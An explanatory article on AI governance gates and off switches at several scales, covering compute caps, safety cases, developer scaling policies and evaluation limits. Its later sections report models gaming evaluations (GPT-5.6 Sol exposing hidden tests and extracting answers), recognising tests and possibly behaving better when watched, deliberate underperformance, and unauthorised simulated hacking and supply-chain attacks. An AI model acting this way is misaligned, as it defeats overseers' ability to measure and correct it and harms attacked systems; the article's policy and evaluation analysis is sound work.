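# Gates on the path to advanced AI, and the off switch as the first safeguard

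## What are gates and off switches?

A gate is a set point in the development or release of an AI system that the developer may pass only after meeting stated conditions. An off switch is any physical or software means by which people can stop an AI system; politicians and journalists usually call it a kill switch. Researchers and lawmakers propose both mainly for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Many of them want the off switch first because they think finding danger at a gate is of little use if nobody can stop the system.

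The proposals respond to a change in what the models do. Two years ago, people knew AI mostly for looking things up and making images, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Frontier models now work through long problems on their own, and some have carried out unauthorised cyberattacks.

### One company and its model

A company building a new frontier model starts by training it. Almost all current AI consists of neural networks, and a neural network is a set of possibly billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. Training software runs the network on a large amount of data, scores the result, adjusts the weights slightly to improve the score, and repeats this many times. Nobody writes instructions that specify the finished model's behaviour. The physicist Anthony Aguirre stresses in *Keep the Future Human* (2025)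 that, as a result, people cannot interpret the weights and developers cannot reliably predict what the system will do. The company therefore has to test its model to find out how it behaves, which is why so many proposed gates depend on tests.

Engineers measure the size of a training run by its total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), and the speed of hardware in FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP (a one followed by 25 zeros) would take 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days, on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ FLOP per second.

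Machines of that size consist of thousands of specialised chips, which companies house in data centres, large buildings with their own heavy supply of power and cooling. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, explain why chips give governments a convenient way to regulate AI: inspectors can detect them in large numbers and count them easily, advanced training needs many of them, and few companies make them. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. They also concede that regulating chips may become less effective, because better algorithms could cut the number that dangerous AI requires.

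When training ends, the company has a file of weights. Running that file to produce output is called inference. Inference is separate from training, though it uses much the same hardware. The company can load the file onto many machines at once, so thousands of customers can use the same model at the same time. Anyone else who has the weights and enough hardware can also run the model, including someone who stole the file or downloaded it after the company published it.

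Our company tests the model and releases it but keeps the weights to itself. Customers send requests over the internet, and the company's data centres process them. Some customers build agents, AI systems that take actions through software tools over many steps. One customer's agent reads incoming invoices, checks them against a database and pays them. The model that selects each step runs in the company's data centres, but the payments happen in the customer's systems, so both organisations have some control over the agent.

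The worst outcome that gates and switches should prevent is loss of control. Barnett and Scher use this term for AI disempowering humanity while pursuing goals that conflict with human interests, and they think extinction would probably follow. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) uses "rogue" for a much broader range of cases, covering any AI that acts outside human control or pursues goals that people did not intend. By that definition, the invoice agent would go rogue if it started opening bank accounts, but humanity would not have lost control of the world. A switch that works well on the invoice agent may not help at all against loss of control in Barnett and Scher's sense.

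### The parts of a gate

Every gate has four parts: a measurement, a threshold, someone who judges whether the system has passed, and a consequence if it has not. Say our company wants to release its model. The company measures how far the model can break into computer networks without help, and it has set in advance a score above which the model counts as dangerous. An outside auditor decides whether the model has exceeded that score. If it has, the company delays the release until it has added safeguards that satisfy the auditor.

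Without the last part, the exercise only produces a report. Proposals differ most on the third part, the judge, which might be the company's own staff, a hired auditor or a government agency. A company that judges its own model has an interest in the result.

What a gate measures also determines when it can operate. A company can calculate the FLOP of a training run before it starts, so a gate based on computation can prevent a model from being created, but the company can test capabilities only once there is something to test. However, a count of operations is a crude guide to danger, and the progress in algorithms that Barnett and Scher mention makes it cruder every year. Somebody also has to be able to check the count. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and Barnett, 2026) proposes limits on training in FLOP,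 which would be verified by tracking AI chips and inspecting how their owners use them.

People use the word "gate" in two senses, which lead to very different policies. In the first sense, a gate is a checkpoint that a developer can pass by meeting the conditions. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends such gates for a single large project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Before each new stage, the project would have to produce a safety case, which is a written argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

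In the second sense, a gate stays closed unless the people who set it agree to open it, whatever the test results. Aguirre wants humanity to "close the Gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, generality and greater intelligence than people have, partly through hard caps on computation. The closing chapter of *Keep the Future Human* allows for opening them after a global dialogue and with strong safety guarantees.

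Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a pair of bills in the US Congress that contain both senses of "gate". Landes outlines the bills in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. The first gate is a checkpoint, where a federal process would review AI development that uses more than 10²⁵ operations of computation. That process does not exist yet, and development above the threshold would have to stop until it does, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. The second gate is an outright ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, which only a further act of Congress could lift.

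### Off switches at three scales

"Off switch" is the more confusing term, because people use it for stopping one agent, for stopping a model, and for stopping an industry.

At the smallest scale, an operator stops a single job or agent, such as an invoice agent that keeps paying the same bill. MuleSoft, a software company owned by Salesforce, sells a product for this called "Agent Kill Switch". According to Axios, an operator can halt one request, session or agent, or in an emergency a company's entire account, and the product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. The underlying model keeps running for everyone else.

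At the middle scale, the developer stops a model everywhere the developer runs it. Ted Lieu's office announced a bill for this scale, the AI Kill Switch Act, on 23 July 2026 (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Indian Express (2026) points out that there is no single plug to pull, because AI systems run across many data centres in different parts of the world, with backup systems that keep work going when something fails. A switch at this scale therefore has to be a rehearsed procedure that reaches all those machines. Even a perfect procedure would reach only the machines the developer controls, so a stolen copy of the weights would keep running on the thief's machines.

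At the largest scale, an off switch would apply to all frontier AI development, in every company and country. Barnett and Scher use "Off Switch", capitalized, for the technical, legal and institutional machinery that would let a legitimate authority halt dangerous AI work worldwide, for decades if necessary. They use a separate term, "Halt", for putting that machinery to use, since it could exist without being used. The name "Off Switch" misleads people. Malo Bourgon of MIRI told Canadian members of parliament, in testimony published on openparliament.ca, that an off switch would not shut down all AI development but would give governments the ability to restrict frontier work if they found the political will. MIRI's *Summary* of the research agenda expects many AI activities to continue even during a long moratorium, including narrow systems for biology and medicine.

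Barnett and Scher complicate matters by also using the term for the emergency shutdown of individual systems. When someone calls for an off switch, it helps to ask what would still be running after it was pressed. President Trump, quoted by Axios, has talked of having "a little gear" to stop a robot that one doesn't like, which would stop one machine. The panel that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appointed in September 2026 is to consider a mechanism that brings an advanced AI system to a complete stop, which is the middle scale. A 2024 proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, would build chips that run only with a valid authorisation. It does not fit any one scale, because how much stopped would depend on whose authorisation lapsed.

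The stages in the life of our company's model show where each device could go.

| Stage | Where a gate could stand | Where a switch could act |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Before the run, on planned FLOP; during it, on interim tests | The company ends the training job or cuts power to the chips |
| Internal testing | Before staff give the model tools or network access | The company ends the test and withdraws that access |
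| Release | Before customers can use the model | The company stops inference on all its machines |
| Customers' agents | Before an agent may, for instance, make payments | The customer or the company stops one agent, session or account |
| Copies elsewhere | Before the weights leave the company, if it means to publish them | Only whoever controls the other hardware can act directly |

The table does not include a halt because a halt would apply to every developer at once, rather than to this model in particular. It would close the gate in the first row, and possibly the later gates too.

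### From Turing's remark to the 2026 debate

The idea of switching off a thinking machine is about as old as the electronic computer. The British mathematician Alan Turing raised it in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk that the BBC's Third Programme broadcast on 15 May 1951. Turing said that a machine that could think might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" Even if people could keep machines subservient, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", they would as a species "feel greatly humbled". His subject was human pride, and he mentioned the switch only in that "even if" clause, so the remark is hardly the early safety proposal that later writers sometimes take it to be. He did take the prospect of machines outthinking people seriously, and thought that if it came at all it would almost certainly come within the next thousand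 years.

Nine years later, Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, took up the practical problem. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine does not necessarily remain open to human interference just because humans made it. His evidence was modest, since it came from programs that could learn to beat their own programmer at checkers after ten to twenty hours of play. He reasoned that if a machine works through its data faster than people can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

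Wiener compared this to ataxia, a disorder in which patients cannot stand because they no longer sense where their limbs are, even if their muscles are sound. Similarly, a working switch is useless to people who lack the information to decide when to use it. This is a reason to join a switch to some form of measurement and so, in present terms, to a gate. Wiener also concluded that if people "cannot efficiently interfere" with a machine once it has started, they had better be sure beforehand that the purpose they gave it is the one they want.

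The question became practical for legislators only in the 2020s. In 2024 Newsom vetoed a California bill that, according to the Indian Express, would have required AI companies to build kill switches. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent running on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives. On 18 September Newsom ordered his panel to study kill switches. The same month, the heads of six technology companies signed an AI safety accord with Trump, which the Associated Press describes as voluntary and concerned largely with internal and external auditors.

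The Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring finds support in both parties for measures ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, but warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Before the vote, Trump had promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority, according to Giella's *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (2026). Lieu wants his bill passed before the old Congress ends. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

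## How would a set of gates work?

The federal review in the Sanders and Casar bills has yet to be designed, but other proposals describe in some detail what developers might have to show at a gate, to whom, and when. Aguirre's plan, written for governments, combines several checkpoints with one gate that stays closed.

### Aguirre's tiers

Aguirre sorts AI systems by three properties. A system has strong autonomy if it can carry out multi-step tasks, or take actions that matter in the real world, without much human oversight, as self-driving cars and financial trading bots do. It has strong generality if it handles a wide range of tasks that nobody specifically trained it for, as OpenAI's GPT-4 did in 2023. It has strong intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best, as AlphaFold does in predicting the shapes of proteins. Aguirre thinks people can manage systems that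 lack one or two of these properties. He expects the most acute danger from systems with all three, because they could replace people altogether.

The number of strong properties determines a system's tier, and the tier determines what the developer must do.

| Tier | Systems in it | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
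| RT-2 | Strong in two | Register with a national authority | Safety case and independent audits, with national approval |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Get national approval for a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing limited risk, plus cybersecurity, controllability, alignment with human values, resistance to misuse and a "non-removable killswitch" |
| RT-4 | Above 10²⁷ FLOP of training or 10²⁰ FLOP per second of inference | Banned until an international agreement lifts the cap | Banned on the same terms |

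If the company from the previous section sells a chatbot that answers all sorts of questions about as well as a good student, the chatbot is strong only in generality, so it belongs in RT-1. It moves to RT-2 if its answers reach expert level, and to RT-3 if it can also run a firm's accounts for days without supervision. The company could not avoid RT-3 by selling the chatbot without tools, because Aguirre counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so.

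Some frontier models of late 2026 would probably fall into RT-3 already. Aguirre counted OpenAI's o3 as strong in intelligence in March 2025. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that its newer model Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find new vulnerabilities in many strongly defended systems and work out how to attack them, all without human direction.

The kill switch is required before release but not before training. A model used only by the company's own staff would need one only if the national authority wrote it into the safety plan. This is a weakness if control can fail before release, as the plan for a centralised project, described below, assumes.

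### The closed gate, in chips and days

RT-4 works differently from the other tiers because Aguirre wants a ban to leave little room for argument. Experts can count operations, which leaves less to dispute than judging whether a model has strong autonomy. Aguirre concedes in *How to not build AGI*, the book's chapter on policy, that computation is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. He expects the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. Unless they were quite low, they would probably not prevent AGI powerful enough to disrupt society, so he relies on the tiers and legal liability to prevent that.

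A developer could evade a cap on training by training a large model, using its output to teach a small one (distillation), and reporting only the small model's FLOP. Aguirre would therefore count every computation that could have changed the system's output, including fine-tuning and the training of any model that supplied data. The count would exclude trial models that people discard on their own judgement, so a company that runs many trials could leave out a lot of computation.

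How big a machine do the limits describe? Aguirre estimates that a speed of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second takes about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or about 100 of the newer B200s, which cost roughly $5 million in early 2025. The inference limit is a hundred times higher, so it corresponds to about 100,000 H100s, or 10,000 B200s at a cost of some $500 million. If a cluster of that size did nothing but train one model, it would reach the training limit after

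10²⁷ FLOP ÷ 10²⁰ FLOP per second = 10⁷ seconds, or about 116 days.

These figures are rough. Chips seldom sustain their rated speed, and at 40% of that speed the run would take 290 days. Aguirre also warns that a chip's speed can vary by a factor of ten or more with the precision of the arithmetic, and he proposes 16-bit operations as the standard. The tenfold gap between his H100 and B200 figures is probably partly due to the B200's faster low-precision modes. If so, the cluster would need more than 10,000 B200s at 16 bits.

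The speed limit applies to running an AI system and does not restrict the size of a training cluster, so a developer with a million H100s could use 10²⁷ FLOP in under 12 days. Aguirre would at first have companies report their computation every quarter, and a run that short could begin and end between two reports. He also wants companies to register runs that reach 10²⁵ FLOP. The cluster of 100,000 H100s would pass that level in about 28 hours, so companies would have to register before the run, based on an estimate of its computation.

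How fast a model could run under the speed limit depends heavily on how the model works. Aguirre estimates that the original GPT-4 needed about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to produce text at the pace of human thought, so the limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second would allow a system to run at about 30,000 times that pace. But o3 used so much computation on each puzzle in ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, that it would have needed around the full 10²⁰ FLOP per second to match human speed.

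### Four stages of closing the gate

In Aguirre's example of how governments could put the caps in place, the US executive branch first cites national security and asks companies to stop any new training run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP. The request goes to every company that is based in the United States, does business there or uses chips made there. The United States also urges other countries to do the same and says it may lift its own pause if they refuse.

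Within about a year, American regulators would set up a register of training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP and impose rules on the makers of AI hardware. Clusters faster than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would then need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. A later section covers this idea.

In the third stage, the United States, China and any other countries that can make advanced chips negotiate an agreement and create an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Countries that join get technical help, and those that stay out lose access to high-end chips. Finally, the hardware reports directly to the agency, and the limits become legally binding in every member country. The agency can lower the limits as algorithms improve, or raise them if it judges that safe, for instance because developers can offer provable guarantees.

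Only the first stage could happen quickly, but it is also the weakest, because it is a request backed by a threat to resume the race. Aguirre notes that the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to entry into force. In the meantime, he wants strict liability for systems that combine the three properties. Their developers would have to pay for harm even if they were not at fault, and executives could be personally liable. Developers could claim an exemption for systems that are weak, narrow or passive, or that stay at no more than a tenth of the caps.

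Aguirre accepts that a cap on computation would not stay useful for long. In image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has fallen by a factor of 2.5 each year. If frontier models followed that trend, a result that took 10²⁷ FLOP would take 10²⁶ after two and a half years. The agency would have to keep lowering the cap, which would subject more and more ordinary computing to it, or switch to gates based on capability or risk.

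### Checkpoints inside a single project

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse's *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* starts from evidence of safety instead. She imagines that the US government has brought AGI development into one project under its control, and asks how that project could stop itself in time. She takes no position on whether the government should centralize development.

The project's technical teams would need permission from a board at four kinds of checkpoint:

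- before pre-training, the main and most expensive part of training, once they have a plan for the run
- after pre-training but before post-training, the further training that adapts the model to particular uses and adds safety features
- before anyone in the project uses the model for research or other work
- before they give the model more access to systems, data or computing power

At each checkpoint, the teams would have to present a safety case, including a plan for emergencies that arise once the model is in use. A supermajority of the board, which would consist mainly of civilian technical experts, would have to agree. An act of Congress would make the board's decisions binding. The board would also set the level of risk it is willing to accept, much as American nuclear regulators require designers to show that a reactor would suffer a large core meltdown less than once in 10,000 years.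 A separate team with no part in managing the risks would estimate the probability of catastrophe each time.

The burden of proof lies with the people who want to go ahead. If they cannot show that the system is safe, the project does not advance, whether because the system is unsafe or because the science is too immature to tell. Hastings-Woodhouse does not think passing a set of tests is enough, because a model may detect that it is being tested and deliberately underperform.

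The checkpoint before pre-training is the hardest to satisfy honestly because there is no model to examine yet. The teams would have to base their case on smaller models and the strength of their containment.

Staff could also stop work between checkpoints. Any member of a technical team who suspected extreme and imminent danger could halt a training run through a designated colleague. That colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The person who called the halt might have to justify it to the internal auditors and the risk team within an hour. If they found the threat credible, the case would go to the board and a senior official some hours later, and the board would make the final decision. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same colleague, because the data centres would have no outside connection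 for a remote switch to use.

Hastings-Woodhouse compares this to Toyota's factories, where anyone on the production line can pull a cord to stop it. She admits that someone could sabotage the project by abusing this power, so she would require senior approval for any halt longer than an hour. Every stop also depends on one person, so the project would need a trained substitute available at all times.

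She concludes that pauses are likely to be necessary. She thinks the project should insist on affirmative evidence of safety, and she doubts anyone will be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced models before it becomes possible to train them.

### The developers' own frameworks

Developers have set most of today's gates for themselves. They first name abilities that would make a model dangerous, then test for them and add safeguards when a model has them.

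Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, lists four thresholds. A model crosses the lowest if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. It crosses the next if it could replace the scarce specialists needed to develop new weapons of that kind. Another threshold covers AI that companies or governments rely on so heavily that it could plausibly carry out sabotage with irreversible effects, and the last covers AI that can automate the work of top research teams.

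For the last of these, Anthropic gives a definition that outsiders could in principle check. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Anthropic illustrates doubling with a baseline year in which more computation and better algorithms together produce a ninefold scale-up. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress, an 81-fold (9 × 9) scale-up.

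Each threshold has two sets of safeguards, one that Anthropic plans to apply itself and a more demanding one that it recommends for the whole industry. On weapons, the company promises to keep filters on user requests and model outputs, along with security against theft. On automated research, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even malicious insiders could not use the model to cause a catastrophe, and says controls should apply to the chief executive too. Anthropic says it cannot guarantee that standard on its own.

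Anthropic's chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must also approve the decision if it rests largely on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it finds that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, it has 30 days to publish an analysis, so the public may learn of the risks only after staff have begun to use the model.

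The original version of the policy committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by GovAI, an AI policy research institute. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. It now reasons that if one developer stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company now promises to delay as needed only if it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate AI research, and it also has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects that the change broke promises that people had relied on in making important decisions. He describes flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle.

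OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas of capability, including biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity. A model that reaches the "High" level needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at Critical. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews one report on what the model can do and another on how well the safeguards work, then advises the company's leadership.

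This structure has some weaknesses. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, welcomes the attention to risks from internal use but objects that OpenAI does not specify how sure it must be that a safeguard works. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the company may also adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided overall risk does not rise.

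Even what triggers a gate can be unclear. Safety experts told Fortune in February 2026 that a model rated High in cybersecurity should have had safeguards against misaligned behaviour. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only for models that could also operate independently for long periods (Fortune, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, 2026).

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a staged process that looks more like Hastings-Woodhouse's. It divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. During research, OpenAI keeps frontier models off the live internet and relies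 mainly on containment and monitoring, because it cannot yet be confident of their behaviour. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the decisions.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, first published in 2024, follows the same general pattern, with thresholds called Critical Capability Levels. According to Hastings-Woodhouse in 2025, OpenAI repeated its evaluations after every doubling of effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more operations, while Anthropic did so at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind at every sixfold increase. A model could therefore grow considerably between tests.

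### Comparing the gates

| Design | What it measures | Who judges | Where the gate stands | If the developer does not pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aguirre's closed gate | Computation | Governments, later an international agency | Before training | The work is illegal |
| Aguirre's RT-3 | Three properties, then a safety case | National authorities | Before training and before release | No approval to train or release |
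| Hastings-Woodhouse's project | Evidence of safety | A board with legal powers | Before training, internal use and any wider access | The project stays at the checkpoint |
| Anthropic | Capability, then a risk assessment | Its chief executive and scaling officer | At the company's own development and release decisions | More safeguards, and a promised delay only if it is in the lead |
| OpenAI | Capability and the strength of safeguards | The company, with oversight from a board committee | Between research, internal use and release | The model stays at its stage |

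Computation is a crude measure, and capability tests can't be run until a model exists. A safety case directly addresses whether a system is safe, but its value depends on how competent and independent its judge is. A sensible system would use all three in turn. Computation would identify the runs that need attention, tests would set the level of concern, and a safety case would determine whether work continues. Aguirre's plan comes closest to this.

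The companies' frameworks are weakest on independence, since the companies judge themselves. The leaders of a government project might also hurry, for fear of losing to another country.

Separate frameworks also make it hard to tell whether two companies hold themselves to the same standard. On 30 November 2026 OpenAI proposed shared thresholds. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each one. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* suggests setting the thresholds mainly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. A model that scores 10 is on average as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so lower is better. To pass the first threshold, developers would have to show that they can still monitor their models, which OpenAI has found harder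 as the models grow more capable. The proposal builds on an essay by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026).

Perplexity tracks capability more closely than a count of operations does, but it is a poor basis for a legal limit. Pachocki himself acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning, as InfoCom reports in *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI calculated its published scores with internal code, so outsiders cannot verify them.

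### Should a pause wait for evidence of danger?

Most of these gates amount to a conditional pause. Work continues until a test reveals a danger or a developer fails to show that a system is safe, and it resumes once someone fixes the problem. An unconditional pause would stop all work above a fixed line, regardless of test results. Aguirre's closed gate is an unconditional pause, although in March 2025 he set the line above every system trained by then.

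People who favour conditional pauses argue that safety researchers learn most from powerful models, so stopping later gives them better models to study. A long pause prompted by alarming test results would also be easier to defend politically than a ban on models that seem harmless. More people can support a rule against building very dangerous systems than a rule against building any system larger than today's, and the conditional rule lets companies continue their current work.

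They also worry that if chips and algorithms keep improving during a blanket pause, developers could make a sudden leap in capability when it ends, a problem known as overhang. Less careful developers outside the pause could catch up while it lasts. A conditional pause has both drawbacks, but they arise only once there is a danger to weigh them against.

The main objection is that the tests may give warning too late, or that companies may learn to game them. Supporters reply that regulators can set a low threshold. For example, regulators could test whether a model can copy itself to other computers and keep itself running, and call a halt when it completes even a modest share of the steps. This would cause some false alarms but leave a margin for error.

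Even a low trigger does not solve the problem of delay. The European Union needed three and a half years for one law, so governments that start negotiating only when the trigger is met will probably finish long after the pause should have started. Aguirre adds that once a system is built, there is strong pressure to use it and a temptation to leak or steal it, so he thinks it unwise to build systems first and then decide whether they are deeply unsafe. A conditional pause therefore needs its laws, inspectors and means of stopping work in place beforehand, and setting those up takes much of the political effort that a ban would.

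Competition is the other difficulty, as events in 2026 show. Anthropic withdrew its general promise to pause because of what might happen if rivals did not, though it acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. OpenAI did pause training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, and now cites the competitive disadvantage as a reason for common standards. According to InfoCom, Anthropic has delayed pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks, for reasons it describes as unrelated to any safety incident. Companies will evidently stop for a while on their own terms, but none of this suggests that a voluntary condition would hold through a long pause while competitors carried on. The condition would therefore have to bind all the companies.

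With that in place, the two positions are closer than they sound. If Hastings-Woodhouse is right that nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for very advanced AI in time, a gate that opens only for such a case would stop development just as a ban would. A gate that closes only when someone proves danger would let the same models through. Who bears the burden of proof would then matter more than whether the pause was labelled conditional in law.

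## Do gates catch danger in time?

Someone has to measure a model before it can pass a gate, regardless of who bears the burden of proof. One of the most closely watched measures of what AI systems can do on their own comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. METR gives a model software tasks and compares its results with how long skilled people need for the same tasks. It then estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. A gate could, for instance, require a safety case for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours.

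At present such a gate would not work, because METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

### Scoring a model that cheats

METR (2026) ran into a second problem in June, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks, its interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests METR would use to score it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon therefore depended on how METR treated these attempts.

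| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Under a 40-hour gate, the model would pass by the first method but need a safety case by the other two. The usual method makes sense for measuring honest work, but it scores extracting an answer the testers have hidden as a failure, even though that skill matters for safety. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that Sol came out about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos by the usual method.

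METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead relied on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores OpenAI supplied to conclude that Sol could not fully automate AI research and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for self-improvement. OpenAI also had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

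Biology poses a different problem because test results can leave the level of risk unclear. Anthropic (2026), explaining why it rewrote its policy in February, describes a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds for biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing doesn't show that the risk is high, since answering questions about biology is a long way from making a weapon. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were also ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

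### Models that recognise a test

A test is also less useful if the model can detect that it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when observed could pass every gate and then behave differently once deployed.

*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025) reports a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests models for deception. The researchers trained two OpenAI models to reason through written rules against covert action, such as deliberately withholding relevant information, before they acted. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness itself reduced covert behaviour. Some of the improvement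 may therefore have come from models recognising the test, and it is not known how much would remain in ordinary use.

METR also observed a good deal of reasoning about the test environment in GPT-5.6 Sol. It found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, since that model might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks tests before release cannot settle the question, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

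OpenAI's next major model, Astra, produced the kind of result METR had described. In OpenAI's "honeypot" test, a model given very hard hacking exercises could attack the surrounding security systems instead of completing the exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests and Astra in none. A different test, by the UK government's AI Security Institute, was less reassuring. It found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated attacks that nobody had authorised, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cybersecurity filters switched off.

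The two results show that the choice of test can reverse the ranking of two models. If a gate had relied on the honeypot alone, Astra would have looked much safer than the other model. The results do not prove that Astra recognised OpenAI's test. The tasks differed, and OpenAI had put particular effort into training Astra to respect explicit restrictions, which may have helped more in one setting than in the other.

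OpenAI now recommends that developers track how often models recognise tests and stop further work when the rate reaches a set level, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. This is a sensible addition, but it depends on the model's reasoning showing that it has recognised a test.

### How quickly a computation cap wears out

Operations are easier to count than dangerous abilities, and a model cannot cheat on the count. But a fixed cap becomes less useful as algorithms improve, as Aguirre accepts. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* each year, a result that takes *C* operations today will take *C* ÷ *gᵗ* after *t* years. At three times a year, a model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP now would need

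10²⁷ ÷ 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP two years later.

Estimates of *g* vary widely. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho et al. (2024) used more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Their confidence interval was 5 to 14 months, which corresponds to a factor of about 5.3 to 1.8 a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed a factor of about four a year in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025).

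| Efficiency gain per year | FLOP needed after two years for a 10²⁷ FLOP result | Time until a tenth of the computation is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 3.9 years |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10²⁶ | 2.1 years |
| 4 times | 6.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 years |
| 5.3 times | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.4 years |

At the middle of this range, a developer could stay under Aguirre's closed gate at 10²⁷ FLOP after two years and still train a model that would have needed nine times that much compute at the start. Enforcement would also get harder, because the 116-day run that once needed 100,000 H100 chips would need only about 11,000, and inspectors are more likely to miss a cluster of that size.

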